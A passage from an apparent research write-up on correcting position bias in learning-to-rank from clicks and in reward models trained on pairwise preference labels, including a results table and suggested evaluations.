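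The team also trained six language models from scratch on the clicks. The scores below cover the first ten results, and relevant results count for more near the top. A random order scores about 6.7.

| Training loss | Correction | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Each result separately | None | 7.25 |
| Each result separately | Two-tower model | 7.46 |
| Each result separately | Inverse weighting | 6.30 |
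| Whole list together | None | 8.48 |
| Whole list together | Inverse weighting | 7.45 |
| Whole list together | Weights learned during training | 7.80 |

Only the two-tower model improved on its uncorrected counterpart, and the best model overall used no correction. Inverse weighting on separate results did worse than chance.

Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. Users may behave in more complicated ways than the position-based model allows. The software learned from results that had reached the first page, while the experts also rated much weaker ones. Experts and users may also want different things. Chapelle and Zhang found that editors' judgments conflicted with users' clicks on a fifth of pairs. If so, a correction could recover users' preferences perfectly and still score no better against the experts' ratings. Hager and colleagues caution that their findings apply only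 to this dataset. Corrections have helped real search engines elsewhere, including the one for scientific articles and Google's email search, where the gain was about 2%.

A reward model with a position term needs to be tested on pairs whose labels position can't have influenced much, for instance labels from careful annotators who saw each pair in both orders. The term will almost certainly improve the model's predictions of annotators' choices, since position influences those choices, but that improvement doesn't show that the model scores responses more accurately.

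None of these papers tests its correction on a reward model trained on real pairwise comparisons in which the position of each response is known. In the closest evidence, Bugakova et al. and Liu et al. improved rankings of fixed sets of items by modelling position. Judges in both studies compared the same items many times, but the training data for a reward model may not include such repeated comparisons.

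HelpSteer2-Preference records which slot each response appeared in, so anyone could train a reward model on it with and without a position term. The comparison would probably reveal little, because the imbalance between slots is so small. A dataset like Copilot Arena's, with randomly assigned slots and a bias many times larger, would be far better for detecting an effect.
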